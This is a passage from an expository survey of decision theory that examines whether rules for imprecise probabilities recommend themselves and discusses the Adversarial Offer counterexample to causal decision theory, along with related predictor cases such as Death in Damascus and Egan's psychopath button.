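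The £10 bet on Paolini's tennis match shows when this causes trouble. The price is again equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, and the person's credences that Paolini will win range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the bet is certain to be on Paolini winning, Γ-Maximin requires the person to buy it at any price below £2. An expected utility maximizer with a credence of 0.2 would do the same, and here Γ-Maximin recommends itself.

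But suppose the bet is equally likely to be on her winning or on her losing. Γ-Maximin still requires the person to buy either bet only below £2. No single credence in her winning fits both choices, since the first fits a credence of 0.2 and the second a credence of 0.8. Whoever wins the match, buying below £2 earns an average of £0.80, while buying below £5 earns an average of £1.25. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids, as a strategy, the choices it requires in the individual problems. This time the range of possible problems is infinite.

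### What E-Admissibility and Maximality forbid

E-Admissibility permits both options in each of the Ellsberg problems. Option 1E is best if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and 1F is best if it is at least 7/30. Option 2E is best if the probability is at most 13/30, and 2F is best if it is at least 13/30. All four strategies therefore follow the theory.

When the person applies E-Admissibility to the strategies, three of the four are permissible. Picking 1E and 2F, the combination Ellsberg's subjects favour, is impermissible because no value of x makes both of them best. E-Admissibility is therefore only weakly self-undermining here.

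Some strategy always survives in cases like this. A strategy that maximizes expected utility according to one function in the credal set picks only options that E-Admissibility permits. Since expected utility theory recommends itself, the strategy is also best according to that function at the second level, so E-Admissibility permits it there too. If every function treats the problem as independent of the state, these are the only strategies that E-Admissibility permits at the second level, apart from those that differ from them only in problems with no chance of arising. A person may then use any function in the set, but may not switch functions between problems if no single function supports all the resulting picks.

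Maximality forbids less. If the two Ellsberg problems are equally likely, it also forbids picking 1E and 2F, since picking 1F and 2E is worth £1 more according to every function. But if the first problem has only a 10% chance, Maximality permits all four strategies. According to each function, some strategy is better than picking 1E and 2F, but no single strategy is better according to all of them. To show that Maximality permits only the strategies of expected utility maximizers, Pettigrew and colleagues need the conditions they used for Γ-Maximin.

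Someone who doesn't want to settle on one function might toss a coin whenever a theory permits two options. When the £10 bet is certain to be on Paolini winning, E-Admissibility and Maximality both permit either choice at any price between £2 and £8. A person who tosses a coin in that range and a person who buys only below £5 each have a 50% chance of buying, but the coin-tosser pays an average of £3.40 per purchase and the other pays £2.50. Tossing the coin costs £0.45 more on average, however likely Paolini is to win. Both theories forbid it as a strategy, although neither forbids any of the individual choices it leads to.

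Pettigrew and colleagues prove similar results for any method of randomizing that gives every permitted option some chance of being picked, as long as no single function in the set supports all the permitted picks. The results also cover people who don't randomize but are unsure how they will pick, if they have exact credences about what they will pick.

A person might instead have imprecise credences about their own future picks. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest a way to extend E-Admissibility to this case, but the extended theory still forbids such a plan unless all the picks fit a single probability function. Maximality can permit it, because the functions disagree about which definite strategy would be better. It isn't clear how anyone would carry out such a plan, except perhaps by tossing a coin of unknown bias.

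### Two bets on one proposition

Pettigrew and colleagues illustrate the need to coordinate with two simpler problems. In each, a person chooses between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £20 if it wins. The bet wins if a proposition X is false in the first problem and if X is true in the second. Suppose the two problems are equally likely, and the person's credal set contains just two functions, one giving X a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6.

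| Pick in the first problem | Pick in the second problem | Value if X has probability 0.4 | Value if X has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 for certain | Bet on X | 9 | 11 |
| Bet against X | £10 for certain | 11 | 9 |
| £10 for certain | £10 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Bet against X | Bet on X | 10 | 10 |

E-Admissibility permits both options in each problem. When applied to strategies covering both problems, however, it forbids taking the £10 in both, and it also forbids betting in both, because neither strategy is best according to either function. A person who would take the £10 in the first problem must therefore be ready to bet in the second.

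The example depends on the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. If the set also contained 0.5, all four strategies would be worth £10 at that probability, and E-Admissibility would permit them all. The example works without a gap if the certain prize is £9.50. Taking the prize is then best in the first problem only if X has a probability of at least 0.525, and in the second only if X has a probability of at most 0.475. E-Admissibility therefore forbids taking it in both problems, even if the set contains every value from 0.4 to 0.6.

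The demand to coordinate is odd, because the person will face only one of the problems. It is easiest to defend in the Ellsberg case with equal chances, where a person who fails to coordinate does £1 worse according to every probability function in the credal set. With the two bets on X, someone who plans to take £10 either way has no such reason to change, because switching to either coordinated strategy gains £1 according to one function and loses £1 according to the other. Maximality permits all four strategies, which seems better for someone who adopted a credal set because they had no grounds for choosing between 0.4 and 0.6.

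### Whether this is just permissive expected utility theory

Some defenders of exact credences are permissivists, who think the same evidence can permit a person to have any one of several exact credences. Someone who follows E-Admissibility and plans ahead will make the same choices as a permissivist who has adopted one of the credence functions in the credal set. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore ask how different the two views are.

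Levi distinguished "imprecise" from "indeterminate" probabilities. Someone has imprecise probabilities if they are committed to one exact probability function but can't tell which, and indeterminate probabilities if they knowingly treat several functions as permissible. Levi thought that someone with imprecise probabilities has to make choices that fit the same function in every problem, while someone with indeterminate probabilities may use different functions in different problems. Applying E-Admissibility to strategies removes this freedom from anyone who plans ahead.

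Levi had already accepted part of the reasoning behind this. The statistician Peter Walley worried about a person who is offered the two gambles in Levi's example separately and refuses both, although together they pay 10 for certain. Levi replied, as Buchak does about Jacob's bets, that someone who expects both offers should consider them together, and that someone unsure what is coming should include this uncertainty in the calculation. Choosing a picking strategy is a way to do that.

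Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that defenders of E-Admissibility can reply that a person can choose as if they had an exact credence without having one. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in X thinks that £10 for certain is worth £2 more than the bet against X. Someone with the two-function credal set has no preference between these options, but isn't indifferent either, because adding 50p to one wouldn't settle the choice. There can also be reasons for and against strategies that don't apply to single options, and one may be the value of settling open choices in a coordinated way.

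On this answer, the two people still differ in what they believe and prefer, but they differ much less in what they do. Pettigrew says in his Oxford lecture that if defenders of these theories tell people to choose a strategy and stick to it, their view amounts to a version of permissivism about exact credences. The main practical difference arises when people meet a problem they never planned for, because E-Admissibility still lets them choose any option that some function in the set ranks best.

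### How the verdict changed

Pettigrew's first verdict on these theories was harsher. His blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) considers a person whose credences in one of two states range from 0.3 to 0.4. This person will face a decision problem with three options and whole-number utilities, and every such problem is equally likely. The post assumes that people pick at random among permitted options. It tests six rules, including Γ-Maximin, E-Admissibility and Maximality, and calculates that each ranks expected utility theory with a credence of 0.35 above itself.

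In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew breaks ties by a fixed rule instead of at random. This makes little difference, because the order of the options is arbitrary and always taking the first does as well on average as choosing randomly. He again finds that E-Admissibility, Maximality and Γ-Maximin can each rank expected utility theory with the midpoint credence above itself, and he calls all three self-undermining without qualification. In one three-option case with credences from 0.3 to 0.6, Maximality also ranks E-Admissibility above itself.

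Unlike the post and the draft, the 2025 article considers people who settle every open choice with the same probability function from their credal set. These people follow E-Admissibility and Maximality without adopting a strategy that either theory forbids. This supports the abstract's claim that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", although Pettigrew and colleagues still find that Γ-Maximin does. The earlier calculations can still be read as a result about people who pick more or less at random, and the article reaches the same conclusion about them.

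### Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion

Some rules for choosing under complete ignorance, including Maximin, use no probabilities at all. The criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in the 1950s considers both the best and the worst outcome of an option, and gives the option the value

λ × (best outcome) + (1 − λ) × (worst outcome),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the person's optimism. Maximin is the special case where λ = 0. If λ = 1, the rule is Maximax, which looks only at the best outcome.

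The 2023 draft shows that all these rules can recommend themselves. Suppose the person knows only that they will face some problem with two options, two states and utilities between 0 and 1. Whatever strategy they adopt, both options might be worth 0 in the actual state, or both might be worth 1. Every strategy therefore has a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 1. The Hurwicz criterion gives every strategy the value λ and so permits them all, including those that follow the criterion.

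Passing in this way means very little, because the rule would also permit a strategy of always picking the worse option. Pettigrew therefore also tests a stricter version, Maximin+, which forbids any option that is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose one option is worth 0 in one state and 1/2 in the other, while a second option is worth 0 and 1 in the same two states. Maximin permits both options, but Maximin+ permits only the second.

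Maximin+ also recommends itself. Every strategy still has a worst outcome of 0, so Maximin+ can forbid a strategy only if another strategy weakly dominates it. If a strategy that follows Maximin+ were weakly dominated, then in some problem the other strategy's pick would be at least as good in both states and better in one. But Maximin+ would forbid the original pick in that problem, so the original strategy couldn't be following Maximin+. With similar additions, Maximax and the Hurwicz criterion also recommend themselves.

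For Maximin, the result doesn't depend on such a wide range of problems. With any finite list of problems, a strategy's worst outcome is the lowest of its worst outcomes in the separate problems. Following Maximin in each problem makes each of these as high as possible, and so makes the lowest as high as possible too. Maximin therefore permits every strategy that follows it in each problem.

The Hurwicz criterion can fail when the range is narrow. Let λ be 1/2, and suppose a person may face a choice between an option worth 0 or 10 and an option worth 4 for certain. If the choice doesn't arise, the person receives a prospect worth 5 or 20. If it does arise, the criterion requires the first option, whose value is 5 rather than 4. But the strategy of picking the first option has a best outcome of 20 and a worst outcome of 0, for a value of 10. The strategy of picking the certain 4 has a best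 outcome of 20 and a worst outcome of 4, for a value of 12. The criterion therefore rules out, as a strategy, the same option it requires when the choice arises.

Maximin's perfect record looks less impressive when compared with Γ-Maximin's failures. If a credal set contains every probability function, an option's lowest expected utility is the utility of its worst outcome, so Γ-Maximin and Maximin recommend the same options in any ordinary problem. Both require a person to decline each of the earlier £1 bets, on Paolini winning and on her losing. Suppose the person knows that they will be offered only one of these bets, with equal chances of either. Accepting whichever bet is offered earns an average of 50p whoever wins, so Γ-Maximin forbids the strategy of declining. Maximin permits that strategy only because it takes no account of the known chances of each offer.

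## The case that one losing choice condemns causal decision theory

Pettigrew's main proof assumes act-state independence, so it can't separate causal from evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer drop the assumption and look for a single choice in which a causal decision theorist hands over money they could have kept by walking away. Newcomb's problem isn't such a case, because a two-boxer always leaves with at least $1,000.

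### Two boxes at a dollar each

In their example, the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both of them think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that she can't predict. With a dollar as the unit of utility, the results are:

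| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer takes B1, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left B1 empty. The purchase therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, and the same is true of B2. Evidential decision theory recommends buying nothing.

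Under causal decision theory, the buyer doesn't treat the choice as evidence about yesterday's prediction. The buyer has credences p₁, p₂ and p₀ that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase, respectively. B1 holds money if she predicted B2 or no purchase, which has probability p₂ + p₀. B2 holds money with probability p₁ + p₀. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The box more likely to hold money is therefore worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 to the buyer, and causal decision theory recommends buying it.

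For example, if the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B1 contains money with probability 0.5 and B2 with probability 0.7. The buyer expects to gain $1.10 from B2 after subtracting its price, so they buy it. Buying nothing is never the best option, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, because the average payoff of the two purchases is at least $0.50 in every column of the table.

A causal theorist doesn't expect a loss when choosing a box. But once they have paid, they agree with the seller's estimate, because they now have evidence that the box they chose is probably empty. They could even have foreseen that they would regret buying it. Someone who accepted a hundred such offers would lose about $25 on average, and if the seller never made mistakes, the buyer would lose a dollar every time. The seller gains whatever the buyer loses, so she has a reason to set up the problem, whereas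 nobody has such a reason in Newcomb's case.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate expectations, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. This version adds a choice before the offer. Letting the buyer undo the purchase for a small fee would be simpler, but a buyer who expected to pay the fee might not buy in the first place.

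The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will pay this, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

On Monday, the buyer foresees buying a box on Tuesday, though they may not know which one. Causal decision theory treats that later purchase like any other future event, so the buyer takes into account that the box will probably be empty. They expect to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so they prefer to pay $0.20 now. They lose the $0.20 whatever the seller predicted, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

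The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer. A third person could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller sealed. The buyer also doesn't need to follow causal decision theory on Monday. An evidential theorist who expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay to avoid the offer, so the problem is the purchase on Tuesday.

A defender can reply, as to any argument from a sequence of choices, that the buyer's Monday and Tuesday selves are separate people. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist's advice changes once the predictor has acted and the person can no longer influence the prediction. In their case, the seller made her prediction before either choice, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that philosophers need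 to do more work on what such sequences show. The argument from the single offer doesn't depend on that work, because someone who rejects arguments from sequences still has to explain why the buyer should take a box on Tuesday.

### Earlier problems with a predictor

Philosophers had been arguing about similar cases for decades. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people almost perfectly, has already written down the city where he expects to find him. The more the man leans towards one city, the more likely it seems that Death will be there, and the better the other city looks. Philosophers call this decision instability. The case is awkward for causal decision theory, but it doesn't show that the theory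 does worse than its rival, since an evidential theorist is just as likely to die, whichever city he chooses.

In Andy Egan's best-known case, from 2007, a man named Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, gives pressing a utility of 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and not pressing a utility of 0. If Paul is initially 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath, pressing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so pressing seems to be the rational choice under causal decision theory.

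Egan's objection rests on the intuition that Paul shouldn't press. Pressing also has an expected loss, with an evidential value of −890 if 90% of those who press are psychopaths. But what causal decision theory recommends depends on Paul's starting beliefs. Once he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that he is a psychopath, it recommends not pressing, and he may well come to believe this by thinking about what pressing would reveal about him. In the Adversarial Offer, no change of belief would make causal decision theory recommend refusing.

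In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz argues that a rational Paul could not decide to press, because by then he would think he was probably a psychopath. He couldn't firmly decide against it either, because that would restore his confidence that pressing was safe. On this view, he should end up undecided, and with Solomon's numbers he would be about 95% inclined not to press.

In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Arif Ahmed argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever objection Newcomb's problem already raises against causal decision theory. But in a later book, he argues that causal theorists can't escape Egan's case by advising Paul not to press. Suppose a second button also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence that Paul is a psychopath. Paul should prefer the second button to doing nothing. If he had to press one of the two, causal decision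 theory would tell him to press the first and save the fee. So, Ahmed argues, the theory must also rank the first button above doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of the first button depends on the alternatives. If Paul has to press one of the two, he expects to press the first and concludes that he is probably a psychopath, so that button is worth much less to him than it was in Egan's case.

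Ahmed's own counterexample, "Dicing with Death" (2014), adds to Death in Damascus a coin whose result Death can't predict. For a small fee d, the man can let the coin choose his city. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. Whatever the man believes about Death's plans, he must think at least one of the cities gives him an even chance of survival or better, so that city is worth at least 5 to him. The coin is worth 5 − d, so causal decision theory never recommends it. Yet people who use the coin survive half the time, while those who choose a city themselves almost always die. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) and add that someone could turn this kind of mistake into a money pump.

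Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* replies that a causal theorist could not settle on either city, so something other than their reasons would have to break the tie. How well they do then depends on what Death can predict.

| What Death can predict | Average for an undecided causal theorist | Average for an evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | 5 | 5 − d |
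| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case, in the third row, is the only one in which the evidential theorist does better. Schwarz thinks that no choice is stable in this case and that even staying undecided is not a solution, since it means certain death.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) doubts that the third row is coherent, since it isn't clear how Death could foresee the outcome of the man's deliberation when the man himself can't. Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles, the kicker should use the gadget. If the goalkeeper picked a side when the kicker stepped onto the pitch and has kept his eyes shut since, Lu thinks the gadget would bring nothing but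 a scar, and says the same about Ahmed's coin. But the second goalkeeper still saves 99% of shots taken without the gadget, so a kicker who agrees with Lu will hardly ever score.

In a more recent answer, Solomon argues that the man should be indifferent between the coin and either city, ignoring the fee. If he chooses a city, his chance of survival is already either 0 or 1, depending on what Death wrote down, and the coin only replaces these with their average. This argument fits the beliefs of a man who is evenly undecided, but it doesn't explain away the survival rates, which he also knows.

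The Adversarial Offer most resembles the Frustrater, a problem from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* A person may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected them to take one of the boxes, the $100 is in the other. If the predictor expected them to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The boxes always average $50, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly between the other two options, people who take a box get only 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 on average. They gain less than the $40 in the envelope, whereas the buyer in the Adversarial Offer ends up with less money than before.

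### Whether the seller can predict the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller in the Adversarial Offer can profit with any predictive accuracy above one half if she chooses the right prize. This answers the possible objection that nobody can predict a causal theorist well enough to set up the offer. With a $3 prize she must be right more than two thirds of the time, but with a $2.10 prize she profits even if she is right only 55% of the time. In that case the buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes and buys it, but loses 5.5 cents on average.

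People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that predicts its opponents' moves in rock-paper-scissors. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost. A buyer could also be a deterministic computer program, which a seller with its source code could predict perfectly. If following causal decision theory required being unpredictable, no such program could follow it.

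In the newest reply of this kind, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that causal reasoning about an unstable problem itself amounts to randomising. Neal's main example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the person also bets on whether the predictor was right. A screen shows the person's tentative choice, and pressing a button switches it. The choice on the screen becomes final at some unknown moment within ten minutes. Each choice starts to look worse once it is on the screen, so the person keeps pressing the button. The final choice depends on such things as passing thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair, and nobody could predict it without simulating the person's thoughts in detail. Neal concludes that forbidding randomising in this problem means forbidding causal decision theory, but leaves open whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer.

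Neal's argument seems to work for a buyer who keeps switching unpredictably between B1 and B2. Such a buyer gets the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. The argument doesn't work for a buyer who calculates once and then acts, as a simple program might, or whose switching follows a pattern.

The buyer could also toss a coin to choose between the boxes, but causal decision theory never ranks the toss above both boxes, because the toss's value is the average of the boxes' values. At best the buyer is indifferent, and someone who breaks ties alphabetically would still take B1 and lose money. An extra cent in one box might break the tie.

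Even a buyer who always tosses a coin when indifferent isn't safe. Suppose the seller can detect whether the buyer tosses a coin to choose a box, and empties both boxes if so. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss of about $1, so causal decision theory forbids it. The theory still recommends buying whichever box is more likely to hold money, so the buyer faces the original problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice.

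*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) adds that, against a predictor who simulates the buyer, a coin helps only if the real buyer's toss is independent of the simulated one. If the two tosses always matched, both buyers would choose the same box, and the real one would find it empty.

### Whether the case matters, and whether buying could be right

Some defenders might say that causal decision theory isn't meant for such cases, just as a car isn't meant to be driven underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's advantages. And if the theory doesn't apply to people or programs that others can predict, we still need one that does.

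A bolder defender could accept the verdict and buy. This has some merit, because people who refuse usually have full boxes in front of them. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. Someone who refuses then has a 0.875 chance of finding $3 in any given box, so they give up an expected gain of 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625. A causal theorist can say that this person, like a one-boxer, passed up money.

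But this doesn't help anyone who acts on it, because buyers mostly find empty boxes. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can blame the predictor for leaving nothing better than $1,000 to take. The buyer here can't make that excuse, because they could have kept the dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that many people accept expected utility theory partly because its rivals lead to sure losses, and that it would be odd for those people to ignore such losses when choosing between its causal and evidential versions.

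### Choices that still look best once made

Another response is to restrict which choices count as rational. Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by the causal calculation to someone who knows they will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Someone who knows they will take one box thinks the million is probably there, and would gain another $1,000 by taking both.

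In the Adversarial Offer, nothing is ratifiable. With the seller's mistakes evenly spread, the options are worth the following to a buyer who knows what they will do:

| The buyer knows they will | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Buy B2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy nothing | 1.625 | 1.625 | 0 |

In each row, another option looks better than the one the buyer is going to choose. An unpredictable coin would help, because buying each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable and earns $0.50 on average. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, a buyer who knows they will toss the coin would rather buy nothing, and again no option is ratifiable.

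In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz answers the two-step version with a similar idea. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes with the beliefs the buyer has before deliberating. He thinks a choice should maximise expected utility when the person makes it, and no choice on Tuesday does, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and does better than an evidential theorist, who buys nothing.

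If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, which again gives no reason to pay on Monday. He also considers the view that decision theory gives no answer to such a problem. Paying the $0.20 could then be sensible for someone who expects to buy a box anyway, much as guarding against one's own mistakes can be.

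So Schwarz agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer that buying a box is wrong, and denies only that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends it. But the causal calculation can't explain why buying nothing would be better, since it never ranks that option first. In his post on Ahmed's case, Schwarz suggests comparing unstable decisions by how good each looks to someone who has made it. By that measure buying a box is worth −0.25 and buying nothing is worth 0. Evidential decision theory assigns the same values, so a causal theorist who uses this rule avoids the loss by ranking the options as that theory does.

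### Changing the theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory and think its defenders must change the theory substantially or give it up. Evidential decision theory and several other theories that recommend one-boxing also recommend refusing the boxes, though they have problem cases of their own.

One possible change is to evaluate whole policies, so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy they would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing on either day is better than paying the $0.20, whatever the seller predicted, so a buyer who compares policies never pays it. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes still looks better than paying the $0.20 or buying nothing. The buyer therefore avoids the certain loss but still loses money in expectation. The change makes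 no difference to the original offer, which has only one decision.

It is also unclear whose decisions belong to a policy. Suppose the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, the money would come from a joint account, and the couple have the same beliefs and decision theory. If that theory is standard causal decision theory, she pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer say they don't know what a theory of policies should tell the couple to do.

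Imprecise probabilities are more promising. The buyer knows how likely each box is to be empty given that they choose it, but has little evidence about which prediction the seller made. Their credal set might therefore contain one probability function that assigns 90% to her having predicted B1 and another that assigns 90% to her having predicted B2. B1 is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 under the first function, and B2 is worth the same under the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest judging each option by its lowest value across the set, a rule called Γ-Maximin. The buyer then keeps the dollar, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every function. Borchert uses imprecise probabilities to defend causal decision theory in a case from Spencer and Wells, and thinks the defence also applies to the Adversarial Offer.

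The result depends on the rule as well as the credal set. As with Levi's two gambles, no single function in the set ranks refusing best, so E-Admissibility still requires the buyer to take a box. Maximality permits refusing but doesn't require it. Γ-Maximin does require refusing here, but a causal theorist who adopts that rule to avoid buying a box accepts a theory that can fail Pettigrew's test.

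Solomon proposes defending causal decision theory in the Frustrater by appealing to risk aversion. Buchak intends her risk-weighted theory as a version of causal decision theory, and it can recommend the envelope when r(p) = p². If the person is 50% confident that the predictor expected them to take the envelope, and 25% confident of each box, each box has a risk-weighted value of (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50 = 31.25, less than the envelope's 40. Solomon also considers a person who keeps updating their beliefs as their inclinations change. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, this person ends up indifferent between the three options but about 85% inclined to take the envelope. Causal theorists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the appeal of the envelope, as they already dismiss the Allais preferences.

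This also helps with Spencer's two-step version, in which a person chooses between a room that pays $35 and a room where they will face the Frustrater. A causal theorist who expects to take a box in the second room prefers the $35, although the envelope in the second room holds a certain $40. One who expects to take the envelope enters the second room.

Solomon doesn't apply the defence to the Adversarial Offer, where it works much less well. With r(p) = p², a box is worth buying only if its chance of holding money is above about 0.58. A buyer who is sure that the seller predicted a purchase, and thinks either box equally likely, will refuse. But once they are set on refusing, each box has a 0.875 chance of holding $3 and a risk-weighted value of about 1.30, so they want to buy. If they keep updating as Solomon describes, they end up only about 5% inclined to refuse. In the Frustrater, someone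 who was predicted to take the envelope could gain only $10 more by taking a box. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who was predicted to refuse could make $2 on either box, and turning that down takes far more caution.

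## Whether failing to recommend itself shows a theory to be wrong

Buchak's theory and Γ-Maximin can each require certain choices in particular problems while forbidding the strategy of making those choices. Pettigrew and colleagues claim that no theory that does this can be correct. A defender can accept the formal results and still ask why the two recommendations have to agree, so the results alone do not establish the claim.

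### Whether a correct theory could forbid itself

One argument is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. It has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that really are impermissible.
2. For some beliefs about which problem will arise, the theory forbids every picking strategy that follows it.
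3. So it is impermissible for a person with those beliefs to choose as the correct theory recommends.
4. But it can never be impermissible to choose as the correct theory recommends.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the theory can't be correct.

Step 4 is too strong as it stands. As Pettigrew notes in the 2023 draft, a correct theory could be a bad guide if nobody could work out its verdicts. But the test assumes that people can follow a theory without effort or error, so a self-undermining theory forbids its own use even under those conditions.

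Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives another reason to doubt step 4. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. In one story, two people share an island and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to make the other work. The victim's best way out is to become someone who visibly ignores threats. Suppose this requires believing that it is always rational to ignore them. Then, on the Self-interest Theory, the victim should adopt a belief that contradicts the theory.

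Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. He denies that this would show the theory to be false, since a theory can be true whether or not people benefit from believing it. Later in his story, the bomb's owner forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and the owner blows them both up. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. So a theory may still be right about particular choices even if it implies that people should adopt a different way of choosing.

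In Parfit's case, the victim gains because the other person can see the new belief and so has a reason to stop making threats. Actually ignoring a threat would still be disastrous. In Pettigrew's case, a picking strategy has no such side effects, because nobody reacts to it and all its value comes from what it picks. Parfit's case therefore refutes step 4 as a general claim, but not a version restricted to cases without side effects.

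Even the restricted version can mean two things. Take the person from the earlier example who has the risk function r(p) = p² and values £5m at twice as much as £1m. There is an 11% chance that they will have to choose between two investments, Safe and Risky, and otherwise they will receive £1m. Buchak's theory requires them to tell a broker to pick Safe, but to take Risky if they face the choice themselves. They can obey both requirements by saying "Safe" if someone asks for an instruction, and taking Risky if nobody asks and the choice arises. They never do anything the theory forbids, since it forbids only adopting in advance a strategy made up of the choices it would later require.

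The argument needs a further principle to produce a contradiction, namely that it can't be wrong to adopt a strategy if every pick in it would be right when its problem arose. This is plausible once costs and side effects are excluded. A plan can look right beforehand and wrong later because the person has learned something in between, but an instruction to the broker already allows for the choice having arisen, and the fact that it has arisen is no evidence about whether the company will survive.

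However, people who reject Independence can reject the further principle for the same reason. The reductio shows what their view commits them to, but it doesn't refute that view from premises they accept.

### Conflicting advice

The other argument concerns someone who is using the theory. When they face the two investments, they know that the theory requires them to pick Risky. They also know that it would have required a strategy of picking Safe if they could have chosen a strategy earlier. Pettigrew and colleagues say that if the theory is correct, this person is in a rational dilemma, because rationality requires a strategy of picking Safe but forbids them to pick Safe.

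This person always has a permissible option, so they do not face a dilemma in the strict sense. Once the choice has arisen, the theory recommends Risky. It is still odd that they would have paid beforehand to stop themselves from choosing it.

It can be sensible to pay to have one's own later choices restricted. Ulysses has good reason to ask his sailors to tie him to the mast, because he expects the Sirens to change what he wants, distort his beliefs or stop him from acting rationally on either. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) lists similar exceptions when discussing an earlier form of the self-recommendation test, which Brian Skyrms described in 1982. In Skyrms's version, a person chooses a decision theory for a whole sequence of problems.

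Meacham describes exceptions in which a theory is not at fault for failing to recommend itself. The first is someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before betting on it. They would like their later self to bet on heads whatever they then believe. In the second, someone who now cares about happiness expects to care only about money later, and would prefer not to act on those later values. The third is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking there. Going and not drinking would be the best strategy, but they should stay at home because they don't expect to stick to it.

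None of these exceptions fits the investor, whose values, memory and self-control stay the same. The investor's strategy also doesn't affect which problem arises, as it might for someone who could take a pill to become a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor acts. Even where no exception applies, Meacham calls a theory's failure to recommend itself only a "prima facie reason to look for some other decision rule", which is much weaker than Pettigrew's conclusion that the theory can't be correct.

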